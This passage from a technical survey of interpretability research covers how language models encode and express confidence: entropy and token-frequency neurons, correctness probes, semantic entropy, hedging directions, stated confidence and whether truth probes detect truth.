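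The weights have to be large because, by the same arithmetic, a vector of length 2 would have stretched the hidden state only from 10 to 10.2. The arithmetic also suggests how such a neuron could lower entropy. Suppose the hidden state already has a component of 8 in the null space, for a total length of 12.8. Adding 5 in the same direction raises the length to 16.4 and flattens the output, while adding 5 in the opposite direction reduces it to 10.4 and sharpens the output. Gurnee and colleagues found an "anti-entropy" neuron, which reduces the divisor and the entropy. The calculation may also explain why an entropy neuron sometimes had the reverse of its usual effect, since the result depends on what the hidden state already contains.

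Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by comparing a neuron's total effect with its direct effect. For the total effect, they fixed the neuron's activation at its average (a mean ablation), let the normalisation recompute its divisor, and measured the average absolute change in loss. For the direct effect, they made the same change but held the divisor at its original value. The fraction

$$1-\frac{\text{direct effect}}{\text{total effect}}$$

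estimates how much of the effect depends on the normalisation. If an ablation changes the loss by 0.10 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, the fraction is 0.8. Over 25,600 tokens of web text, 100 randomly chosen neurons had nearly equal total and direct effects. For the six entropy neurons the gap was substantial, and for some of them the direct effect was only a small part of the total.

They found neurons of this kind in GPT-2 Small and Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. The normalisation accounted for roughly 80% of the effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models. Most of the effect in those two families therefore comes from some other mechanism, and the account above only partly describes their neurons.

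Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this mechanism in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* by replacing the normalisation's changing divisor with a constant. They did this one layer at a time, fine-tuning GPT-2 after each replacement. A constant divisor scales the logits by the same amount whatever the length of the hidden state, so an entropy neuron should have almost no effect. Ablating any of the three strongest entropy neurons increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but did not change it in the version without normalisation.

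The altered model was also overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues doubt that the loss of the entropy neurons explains all of the overconfidence, because the rest of the network also has to handle hidden states of more varied size. Ordinary fine-tuning, with the normalisation left in place, also weakened the neurons, though not completely. The experiment strongly supports the mechanism, but it doesn't show how much of GPT-2's calibration depends on these neurons.

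### Hedging on ordinary text

Stolfo and colleagues studied neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, one of the model's strongest entropy neurons. They ran the model on ordinary text and reset the neuron to its average whenever it rose above that value. They found that the neuron slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong, which they call hedging. In one passage, the model confidently and wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting spike in loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B showed the same pattern.

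Any flattening of the output produces the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't show that the neuron detects mistakes. In the table above, dividing the logits by 1.5 raises the loss by 0.14 when the first token is correct and lowers it by 0.52 when the second is. If one of those two is always correct, the division lowers the average loss as long as the second is correct more than about 22% of the time. A neuron could therefore improve the model's predictions by activating in kinds of text where the model tends to be overconfident, without any information about which predictions are wrong.

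### Neurons that follow word frequency

When a model is very uncertain about the next token, a sensible fallback is to give each token a probability close to its frequency in text generally. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia 410M's output does move closer to these frequencies as its entropy rises. They chose this model because its training text is public, so they could count the tokens. They then looked for neurons that control this shift, which they named token frequency neurons.

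The method needs a direction in the space of logits that corresponds to frequency. They took the logarithm of each token's frequency and subtracted the average:

$$v_{\text{freq},i} = \log p_{\text{freq},i} - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_j \log p_{\text{freq},j}.$$

In a vocabulary of three tokens with frequencies of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the log frequencies minus their mean are 1.48, −0.19 and −1.29. Adding these values to three equal logits and applying softmax reproduces the token frequencies, while subtracting them favours the rare tokens. A token frequency neuron therefore shifts the logits of common and rare tokens directly and by different amounts, whereas an entropy neuron acts mainly by rescaling all the logits.

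The test resembles the one for entropy neurons. After ablating a neuron, Stolfo and colleagues restored the logits' original component along $v_{\text{freq}}$ and checked how much of the change in loss remained:

$$\tilde l = l' + \frac{(l-l')^\top v_{\text{freq}}}{\lVert v_{\text{freq}}\rVert^2}\,v_{\text{freq}},$$

where $l$ and $l'$ are the logits before and after ablation. For some neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, the frequency direction accounted for about 60% of the effect. In Pythia 1B these neurons altered the distance from the frequency distribution about as much as entropy neurons did. In GPT-2 Small the entropy neurons had a much larger influence on that distance.

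When neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M activates more, the model's output distribution moves closer to the overall token frequencies and its entropy rises. Unexpectedly, the neuron does this by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model, on average, overpredicts common tokens, so suppressing them brings its output closer to the true frequencies.

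*Emergent Specialization* (2025) extends the analysis to last-layer neurons that come to specialise in rare tokens during training. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) identifies a small group of neurons with an outsized influence on rare-token predictions and finds no equivalent group for common tokens. The neurons in the group activate together although they are scattered through the layer.

### Repeated text

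Repeated text is a cleaner test because high confidence is justified there. Transformers contain induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages to make 200-token inputs. On the second copy, GPT-2 Small's loss and entropy both fell sharply, and four of the six entropy neurons changed their activation substantially.

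They then fixed each neuron's activation during the second copy at its average from the first. Fixing neuron 2378 reduced the output entropy by up to 70%. The entropy was already low by that point, so the absolute change is smaller than the percentage may suggest. In 1,000 natural passages that contained a repeated six-token phrase, the largest reduction was 20%. The neuron therefore makes the model less confident than it otherwise would be when text repeats. Another neuron, 2870, activates strongly only over the first few repeated tokens. That could be useful because a second "Mr." in an article often, but not always, precedes the same surname as the first.

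Stolfo and colleagues also looked for what activates neuron 2378. When they disabled the strongest induction head by forcing it to attend only to the first token, the neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average output during repetition, the activation stayed near 8. This average keeps what is common to all repetition but removes information about the particular token, so the neuron seems to depend mostly on a general signal that text is repeating. The signal probably passes through other components, because the induction heads had no strong direct connection to five of the six neurons.

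Token frequency neurons also respond to repetition, but some of them have the opposite effect. Neuron 417 of Pythia 410M flattens the output in ordinary text, but holding it at its average value raised the entropy on repeated text, so it must have been sharpening the output there.

### Stored knowledge and the prompt

If entropy neurons restrain confidence in repetition, they might also affect whether a model copies a false claim from its prompt. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Copying Modulation* with inputs such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can complete the second sentence with Italy (copied from the prompt), France (from its stored knowledge) or something else. They fixed the entropy neurons at their average activation and counted how often the source of the answer changed. As a control, they did the same with 100 random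 sets of other neurons from the last layer, each containing as many neurons as the entropy set.

They selected neurons by LogitVar and $\rho$ and ignored weight size, because the neurons that met these criteria in Llama-3-8B had smaller weights than other neurons. Large weights therefore don't reliably identify entropy neurons outside GPT-2. The table gives the results, with the average for the random sets in brackets.

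| Model | Share of last-layer neurons | Answers that changed source | "Something else" to copied | Stored to copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.11% | 0.1% | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.15% | 1.0% | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.07% | 0.5% | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

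Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the prompt in favour of stored knowledge. There is some support for the claim that they inhibit copying. In four of the five models, ablating them turned "something else" answers into copied ones more often than ablating random sets of neurons did. The evidence that they favour stored knowledge is weak. Ablating them clearly shifted answers from stored knowledge to copying only in Mistral-7B, and in three models ablating the random sets caused this shift more often. In Llama-3-8B, ablating entropy neurons also moved 3.1% of the "something else" answers to stored knowledge, compared with 0.1% for the random sets. All the effects are small, with at most 1% of all answers changing source.

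It is odd that any answers changed, because Tighidet and colleagues always took the most probable token, and dividing every logit by the same number can't change which token that is. Llama-3-8B's normalisation adds no learned shift, so in that model the changes must have come from the neurons' direct effect on the logits.

Xu (2026) found in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* that this direct route can matter a good deal. Xu replaced the part of the final hidden state that lies in the smallest 5% of singular directions with its average, keeping the normalisation's divisor fixed. Across ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, this changed the most probable token in 25 to 48% of documents, compared with 10 to 29% for random changes of the same length. The vocabulary as a whole varies little along a direction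 with a small singular value, but the few most plausible tokens can still differ along it. For example, after "She poured the milk into the", a small difference between two logits may determine whether "cup" or "glass" is more probable.

"Null space" is therefore a misleading name for these directions if it suggests that they don't affect which token ranks first. But Xu's result doesn't refute the account of entropy neurons, because the experiment replaced everything the hidden state contained in a wider band of directions than Stolfo and colleagues used, while an entropy neuron adds only one vector there.

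### Corrections before the last layer

All of these neurons are in the last layer, but confidence also changes earlier. Joshi and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the hidden state after each layer, to see what the model would have predicted if it had stopped at that layer. They measured accuracy and calibration error on MMLU, a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects.

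| Model | Accuracy starts to rise | Accuracy settles | Calibration error rises | Calibration error falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | layer 22 | layer 26 | layers 25–28 | layers 28–31 |
| Llama-3-8B | layer 15 | layer 17 | layers 25–28 | layers 28–31 |
| Mistral-7B | layer 16 or 17 | layer 24 | layers 24–28 | layers 28–31 |
| Llama-2-7B | layer 24 | layer 27 | layers 25–27 | layers 28–31 |

In each model, the predictions first become overconfident and then better calibrated, with little further change in accuracy. Joshi and colleagues call the last stage a confidence correction phase. Because it lasts for three or four layers, last-layer entropy neurons can't cause all of it. The researchers plot the calibration errors without stating values, so the size of the correction is hard to judge. The method is also limited because middle layers don't normally feed straight into the unembedding,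 so the overconfidence at layer 28 is in a prediction that the model never makes.

The pattern was clearest on MMLU. On tests of grammar, cause and effect, and sentiment, Phi-2's accuracy kept rising gradually through the later layers, so better calibration was hard to separate from better answers.

Joshi and colleagues then looked for a direction in Phi-2 that controls the correction. With $A_i$ as the residual stream after layer $i$, they averaged the directions in which the last three layers move it:

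$$\hat c = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=29}^{31}\frac{A_i-A_{i-1}}{\lVert A_i-A_{i-1}\rVert}.$$

Adding a small multiple of $\hat c$ to the residual stream lowered the calibration error and left accuracy intact. A direction computed from humanities questions also worked on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The direction doesn't lie mainly in the null space, which suggests that it works differently from the entropy neurons. But the same procedure gave no consistent improvement in Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B, so there is evidence for a single direction behind the late correction in only one of the four models that show it.

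Joshi and colleagues also tested the null space by removing the smallest 5, 10 and 15% of singular values from Phi-2's unembedding matrix. Accuracy stayed about the same, while calibration improved at some layers and worsened at others. Xu's larger effects may partly reflect the task, since Xu measured predictions over the whole vocabulary and Joshi and colleagues measured a choice among four letters.

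### Sharpness and truth

Entropy neurons control how sharp the output is, but none of these experiments shows that they respond to whether an answer is true. The rescaling is the same for a confident "Canberra" and a confident "Sydney". To show that a neuron responds to error, researchers would need to find that it activates more for wrong answers than for right ones when the rest of the network is equally confident in both. Stolfo and colleagues didn't test this. They studied next-token prediction in general text and left question answering to future work. They also acknowledge that entropy is only a rough proxy for confidence.

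The directions that the neurons write to may nevertheless carry information about correctness. *HARP* (2025) describes a detector for hallucinations, meaning fluent but false or unsupported output, whose only input is the part of the hidden state in the smallest 5% of singular directions. It outperformed existing detectors and stayed accurate across datasets. This is evidence about what a classifier can read from a whole subspace, to which many components contribute. Xu found that the leading candidates differ along these directions, so the detector may be picking up which tokens are close alternatives for the model's output. The clearest known trigger for the entropy neurons themselves is repetition, which can occur in false text as easily as in true text.

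## Do hidden states show how sure a model is, and does it say so?

Whatever entropy neurons respond to, other signals in the hidden states predict to some degree whether an answer will be right, often before the model starts writing. In most of the models tested so far, the confidence a model expresses matches those signals only loosely.

### Before the answer

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test by the AI company Anthropic. The researchers trained language models to estimate, from a question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". They measured the true probability as the share of the model's own sampled answers that were right. Models trained on trivia also generally gave higher estimates for the arithmetic, coding and story-completion questions they could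 answer than for those they couldn't, although the estimates were poorly calibrated on these new tasks. The estimates rose when the researchers added a relevant document or a useful hint, even though the training questions came with neither.

Such an estimate might only track how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of about equal ability trained on different text. Each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, but training on the other model's results made only a small difference. The estimates therefore probably captured mostly general difficulty. The models also learned this task through fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show that the estimate existed beforehand.

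Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for an existing signal in six unmodified models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each question, they saved the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, let the model answer, and marked the answer right or wrong. The probe was the difference between the two groups' mean hidden states. They computed it on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, and tested it on five other datasets. They compared it with a classifier given only the question's text, encoded as numbers by a separate OpenAI model, and with the confidence the model stated when asked for a percentage. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

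| Test questions | Direction from trivia | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

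On trivia, the text-only classifier beat the hidden states in five of the six models, so much of what predicts success is in the wording of the question. The direction transferred much better than the text classifier to questions about people, cities and sums. Stated confidence was usually the weakest predictor of the three, with exceptions such as Llama 3.3 70B on simple sums, where it had an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.84 for the direction.

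Some models replied "I don't know" despite being prompted for an answer in a fixed format. The questions that got this reply scored even lower along the direction than those the models answered incorrectly, so at least at this extreme, the models' wording matched the internal signal.

The direction failed on GSM8K. It worked well on questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so the failure can't be fully explained by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' suggestion that models may represent factual and arithmetic correctness differently. GSM8K problems also take several steps, and whether a model will make a mistake in a later step may not yet be determined when it has only processed the question. Directions trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well, though, so the hidden states do contain some information about success on these problems, represented along a different direction.

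If a model's success depends on its reasoning, a probe should predict that success better once the reasoning has begun. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) trained a probe on hidden states from partway through the reasoning of Qwen3 models that could ask a stronger model questions. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.157 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.121 for the 14-billion one. Always predicting 0.5 would score 0.25. But the probe's scores are hard to interpret without the models' accuracy, because if a model is right 86% of the time, predicting 0.86 for every problem scores 0.12.

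A better check compares several answers to the same question, since they all share its difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with Ouro, a model that runs its hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. Before the answer appeared, the hidden states scored 0.131 higher at predicting correctness than a classifier that used only the words written so far. When answers to the same question were compared, the hidden states scored 0.655 and the classifier 0.611, and the uncertainty interval for the difference ran from −0.035 to 0.124, which includes zero. The hidden states' advantage might therefore come mostly from detecting which questions are hard.

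A problem's difficulty can be easy to measure without looking inside the model. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models had to write the conclusion that follows from a set of premises. When the test problems differed from the training ones, four features of the problem, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success better than any probe of the hidden states just before the answer. A question-only probe is therefore weak evidence that a model represents its own ability unless it is compared with features like these, though the hidden states may still contain more information than the features do.

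### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A model can fail on a question because it has no facts about the person or thing in it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features that respond to this condition in two Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a hidden state as a sum of a few active features, each with its own direction.

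Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the cases in between. They scored each feature by the share of unknown entities on which it was active minus the share of known ones. A feature active on 90% of unknown entities and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. They kept the features with the highest minimum score across the four kinds of entity, which favours features that aren't specific to one kind. The highest-scoring features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

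These features affect what the model does. Adding the "unknown" direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known player. Editing the weights so that no component could write along that direction greatly reduced refusals. Adding the "known" direction could make the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The added vectors were very large, about twice as long as the hidden state, although random features at the same strength provided a control. The effects were smaller in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

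The same features had much less influence on what the model reported about itself. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and steering the features shifted the answer only slightly.

Recognising a name doesn't guarantee a correct answer, so the researchers also searched for features that separate right answers from wrong ones when the model doesn't refuse. The best feature in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model did this with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it is active on phrases about missing information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. It may therefore represent the general idea that something is unknown, which the model also applies to its own answers.

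### Disagreement among sampled answers

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, whether or not they are right. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. A second model does the grouping, and it puts two answers together if each implies the other. With $n_k$ of the $N$ answers in group $k$,

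$$H_{\text{SE}} = -\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\log\frac{n_k}{N} = -(0.6\log 0.6 + 0.3\log 0.3 + 0.1\log 0.1) \approx 0.90 .$$

Ten answers with one meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give $\log 10 \approx 2.30$.

The method takes a lot of compute because it needs several answers to each question and then a comparison of their meanings. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) cut the number of samples by 41% on average with a Bayesian estimator. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tried to avoid sampling after training. They computed semantic entropy for many questions, split the values into high and low, and trained a logistic regression to predict the category from a single hidden state. The labels come from the model's own answers, so training needs no answer key.

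The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95 at the end of the answer, and only slightly less well at the end of the question. Some of the highest scores were misleading. One biomedical dataset contains many yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings, so a probe could score well by recognising the type of question. Adding a passage that contained the answer gave stronger evidence. It raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on trivia from 26% to 78% and lowered its semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimate also fell, although its training data had included no such passages.

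Kossen and colleagues also used the probes to detect wrong answers. On datasets used in training, the probes did about as well as probes trained directly on correctness. On a dataset left out of training, they did better by about 2 to 11 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100), depending on the model and the length of the answers. The researchers explain that semantic entropy is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the world and on an imperfect answer key. A probe trained on correctness may also pick up which subjects the model happens to do well in.

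A later test was less favourable. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared how well such a probe and semantic entropy, computed from samples, detect wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B. The probe used the hidden state at the end of the question.

| Questions | Probe | Sampled semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.67 | 0.79 |
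| NQ-Open (questions from web searches) | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| PopQA (facts about people and things of varying fame) | 0.70 | 0.71 |

On NQ-Open, the probe performed close to chance. Ghosh and colleagues found that a classifier using the question's words often predicted answer disagreement as well as an early-layer probe did, which also suggests that some of the signal comes from the type of question. Such a probe also can't catch an error that the model makes every time. When asked to divide a third by a half, Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly answered 6 instead of two-thirds, and its sampled answers had a semantic entropy of zero.

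### A direction for hedging

Ji and colleagues mainly studied verbal uncertainty, the doubt an answer conveys in its wording. For example, "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" expresses more doubt than "Bournemouth". They asked whether a direction in the hidden states controls verbal uncertainty, and how closely that uncertainty follows semantic entropy.

Ji and colleagues prompted three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama, Mistral and Qwen) to answer briefly and to hedge if unsure. Llama-3.1-70B rated how much doubt each answer expressed, and each question's score was the average over several sampled answers. Ji and colleagues then took the questions with the highest and lowest scores. At every layer, they computed the average difference between the two groups' hidden states at the last token of the question and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction. From the middle layers onward, the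 two groups formed separate clusters. In those layers, the directions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA had high cosine similarity, according to the paper, which plots the values without stating them.

Adding the direction to the hidden states made the answers more doubtful, and subtracting it made them more assertive. A direction computed on TriviaQA had the same effect on the other two datasets. The effect was weaker in Qwen than in the other models, probably because its hidden states are longer, so a vector of fixed length changes them proportionally less. Because a language model had both chosen the training examples and scored the results, the researchers repeated the experiment with a direction based on similarity to stock phrases such as "I simply don't know", and this direction also worked.

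Doubt expressed in the wording correlated only moderately with semantic entropy. Averaged over the three datasets, the correlation was 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.28 for Mistral, 0.32 for Qwen and 0.60 for Llama-3.1-70B. For Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA alone, it was 0.05, which probably exaggerates the mismatch because the model refused 43% of the questions. If all ten sampled answers are "I don't know", they share one meaning, so the semantic entropy is zero even though the wording is as doubtful as possible. But many wrong answers were worded confidently even though their meanings varied, and those can mislead users.

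To reduce them, Ji and colleagues steered each suspect answer by the gap between the two kinds of uncertainty:

$$\alpha = \min\big(\max(s - v,\,0),\,\alpha_{\max}\big),$$

where $s$ is the semantic entropy divided by its maximum and $v$ is the doubt in the wording. The ten answers about Australia give $s = 0.90/2.30 = 0.39$. If the wording scores 0.10 for doubt, $\alpha$ is 0.29. If the wording is already more doubtful than the samples justify, the formula leaves it alone. The table gives averages over the three datasets, in per cent of all questions.

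| Model | Confident wrong answers | Hedged wrong answers | Refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 0 → 3.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 48.5 → 46.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 0 → 6.3 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 45.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 0 → 8.5 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 0 → 3.5 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 64.1 → 62.9 |

Confident wrong answers fell by an average of about 30% from their starting level. In every model except Qwen, refusals rose by more than hedged wrong answers did. Correct answers fell by 1 or 2 points. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much worse a confident error is than no answer.

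Random vectors of the same size also reduced confident wrong answers somewhat. For Llama-3.1-8B on NQ-Open, these answers fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with random vectors and to 26.2% with the hedging direction, so the direction mattered. On TriviaQA, they fell from 23.3% to 20.1% with random vectors and to 19.0% with the hedging direction, so most of the benefit there may have come from disturbing the model in any direction.

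### Confidence as a number

Many applications need the model to state its confidence as a number instead of a hedge. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that small chat models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The entropy of their output from a single pass separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 frontier models, and several had worse Brier scores than a random baseline despite reasonable accuracy. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. Developers can train models to report better numbers, although *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning works poorly when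 a model's stated values start out bunched together.

The poor numbers could mean that the model has no better estimate, or that it has one but its stated confidence doesn't reflect it. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue for the second explanation. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions. They prompted each model for only an answer, only its confidence that it could solve the problem, or both. They ran the model 50 times on each question to measure how often it was right. They then trained linear probes to predict this accuracy from hidden states under the answer-only prompt, and the stated confidence from hidden states under the confidence-only prompt.

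In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance on test questions, and the confidence probe explained up to 85%. The cosine between their weight vectors stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so the two directions were almost at right angles.

Probes with weights at right angles can still give correlated outputs. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, each with variance 2, and their covariance is 1. A probe that uses only the first number and a probe that uses only the second have perpendicular weights, but their outputs correlate at 0.5. Miao and Ungar therefore ran further tests on ten directions for accuracy and ten for confidence. The average angle between the two groups was 76 to 80 degrees, compared with about 79 for random groups. Removing all ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96 to 99% of its explained variance. Removing the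 confidence directions affected the accuracy probe more, leaving it with 72 to 96%. The strongest correlation between any combination of accuracy directions and any combination of confidence directions was 0.40. The two signals are therefore mostly separate in this model but overlap a little.

The angle also depends on the method and the prompt. When Miao and Ungar used differences of means instead of regression weights, the cosine under the confidence-only prompt rose to +0.26 at layer 21. Under the prompt that asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell to −0.63 at layer 15, so the hidden states for high confidence shifted in roughly the opposite direction from those for high accuracy. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model treats signs of effort as signs of competence. But that prompt asks for the rating first, and the paper generally takes hidden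 states from the end of the prompt. If it did so here, the model hadn't yet done any reasoning that could contaminate the rating, and the change must come from the instruction to solve the problem.

To steer stated confidence, Miao and Ungar built a confidence direction from eleven versions of the prompt, with notes ranging from "assume you are likely wrong" to encouragement to trust its own reasoning. Within each question, they subtracted the average hidden state for ratings below 25% from the average for ratings above 75%, which removes the effects of topic and difficulty. They say this also controls for the framing of the prompt, but the framing is what made the ratings differ, so the direction may partly represent an instruction to give a low or high number. On mathematics problems, steering with this direction moved Llama's average stated confidence from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%,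 depending on the sign. Qwen was less responsive on some datasets. A direction computed on mathematics also shifted ratings on the other three datasets.

They then combined the two directions. The accuracy probe estimated the model's chance of success on each question, and steering pushed the stated confidence towards that estimate. Calibration error on mathematics fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. This is good evidence that the hidden states contain a usable estimate. It doesn't show that the model can use that estimate unaided, because the probe extracted it and supplied it as the target for steering. A user could also read the probe's estimate directly, without steering the model.

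Kumaran and colleagues found a closer link between internal evaluation and stated confidence. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a Google model several times larger, which rated its confidence after giving an answer. Its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71. To find where the ratings came from, the researchers took the hidden state at the line break just after the answer to one question and copied it to the same position in another. Copying from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one lowered the model's rating, and copying in the other direction raised it. Copying between answers of similar confidence had no such effect. The model processes this line break before it reaches the request for a rating, so it apparently evaluates the answer before being asked to and retrieves the result later. The stored evaluation also predicted the rating better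 than the probabilities of the answer's tokens alone.

These results needn't conflict with Miao and Ungar's, because judging an answer that is already written is a different task from predicting success on an unsolved problem. Kumaran and colleagues also steered at the last token before the answer, where question-only probes read the hidden state, but this didn't change the stated confidence. A model may therefore encode a useful estimate of its chance of success at the end of the question and later state a confidence that depends little on that estimate.

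## Is the probe reading truth or something that goes with it?

A probe learns whatever best separates the true sentences from the false ones in its training data. If the true sentences are also more probable or more familiar, the probe can score well without detecting truth. The table lists the main properties a probe might detect instead of truth, with a test for each.

| What the probe may detect | Why it goes with truth | What would tell them apart |
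|---|---|---|
| Probability of the text | Writers state facts more often than random falsehoods | True sentences that are improbable and false ones that are probable |
| What people commonly say | Most widely repeated claims are true | Popular misconceptions |
| Familiarity of the subject | Models make fewer mistakes about famous people and places | Right and wrong answers about equally famous subjects |
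| Length or style of the answer | A dataset's right and wrong answers may come from different writers | A classifier that uses only length, and answers rewritten in another style |
| Recall of an association | Strong associations usually lead to right answers | Wrong answers that come from equally strong associations |

Marks and Tegmark's negated sentences served as a test of the first rival, and probability alone couldn't explain their probes' success.

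### Probes without labels

Methods that use no labels are especially prone to this problem. One such method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a probe whose probabilities for "yes" and "no" add up to 1. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues criticised CCS in 2023. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) summarises their result as showing that for any CCS probe, there is an arbitrary probe with the same loss.

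This can happen because a probe can reach zero loss without tracking truth. Suppose a probe gives 1 to the "yes" text and 0 to the "no" text when the question mentions an animal, and does the reverse when it doesn't. Every pair adds up to 1 and the smaller probability is always 0, so the loss is zero. The same is true for any other property of the questions. Farquhar and colleagues found experimentally that unsupervised probes miss a model's knowledge when some other feature is more prominent. Labels rule out arbitrary features like this one, but not features that happen to match the labels.

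### Common misconceptions

TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that invite popular but false answers. Cho and colleagues used it to compare probes with three scores from the model's output. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. The other two are the entropy of the next token and semantic entropy, computed here from five sampled answers. The table gives AUROCs.

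| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The gap nearly disappears on ordinary questions. In a second experiment with Qwen2-7B, Cho and colleagues compared the same P(True) prompt with a detector on four datasets. The detector measures whether a hidden state is closer to the average for correct answers or the average for incorrect ones.

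| Dataset | P(True) | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| FEVER (factual claims) | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.93 | 0.91 |

P(True) for Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA is 0.64 in one experiment and 0.48 in the other, so the exact size of the gap depends on the set-up.

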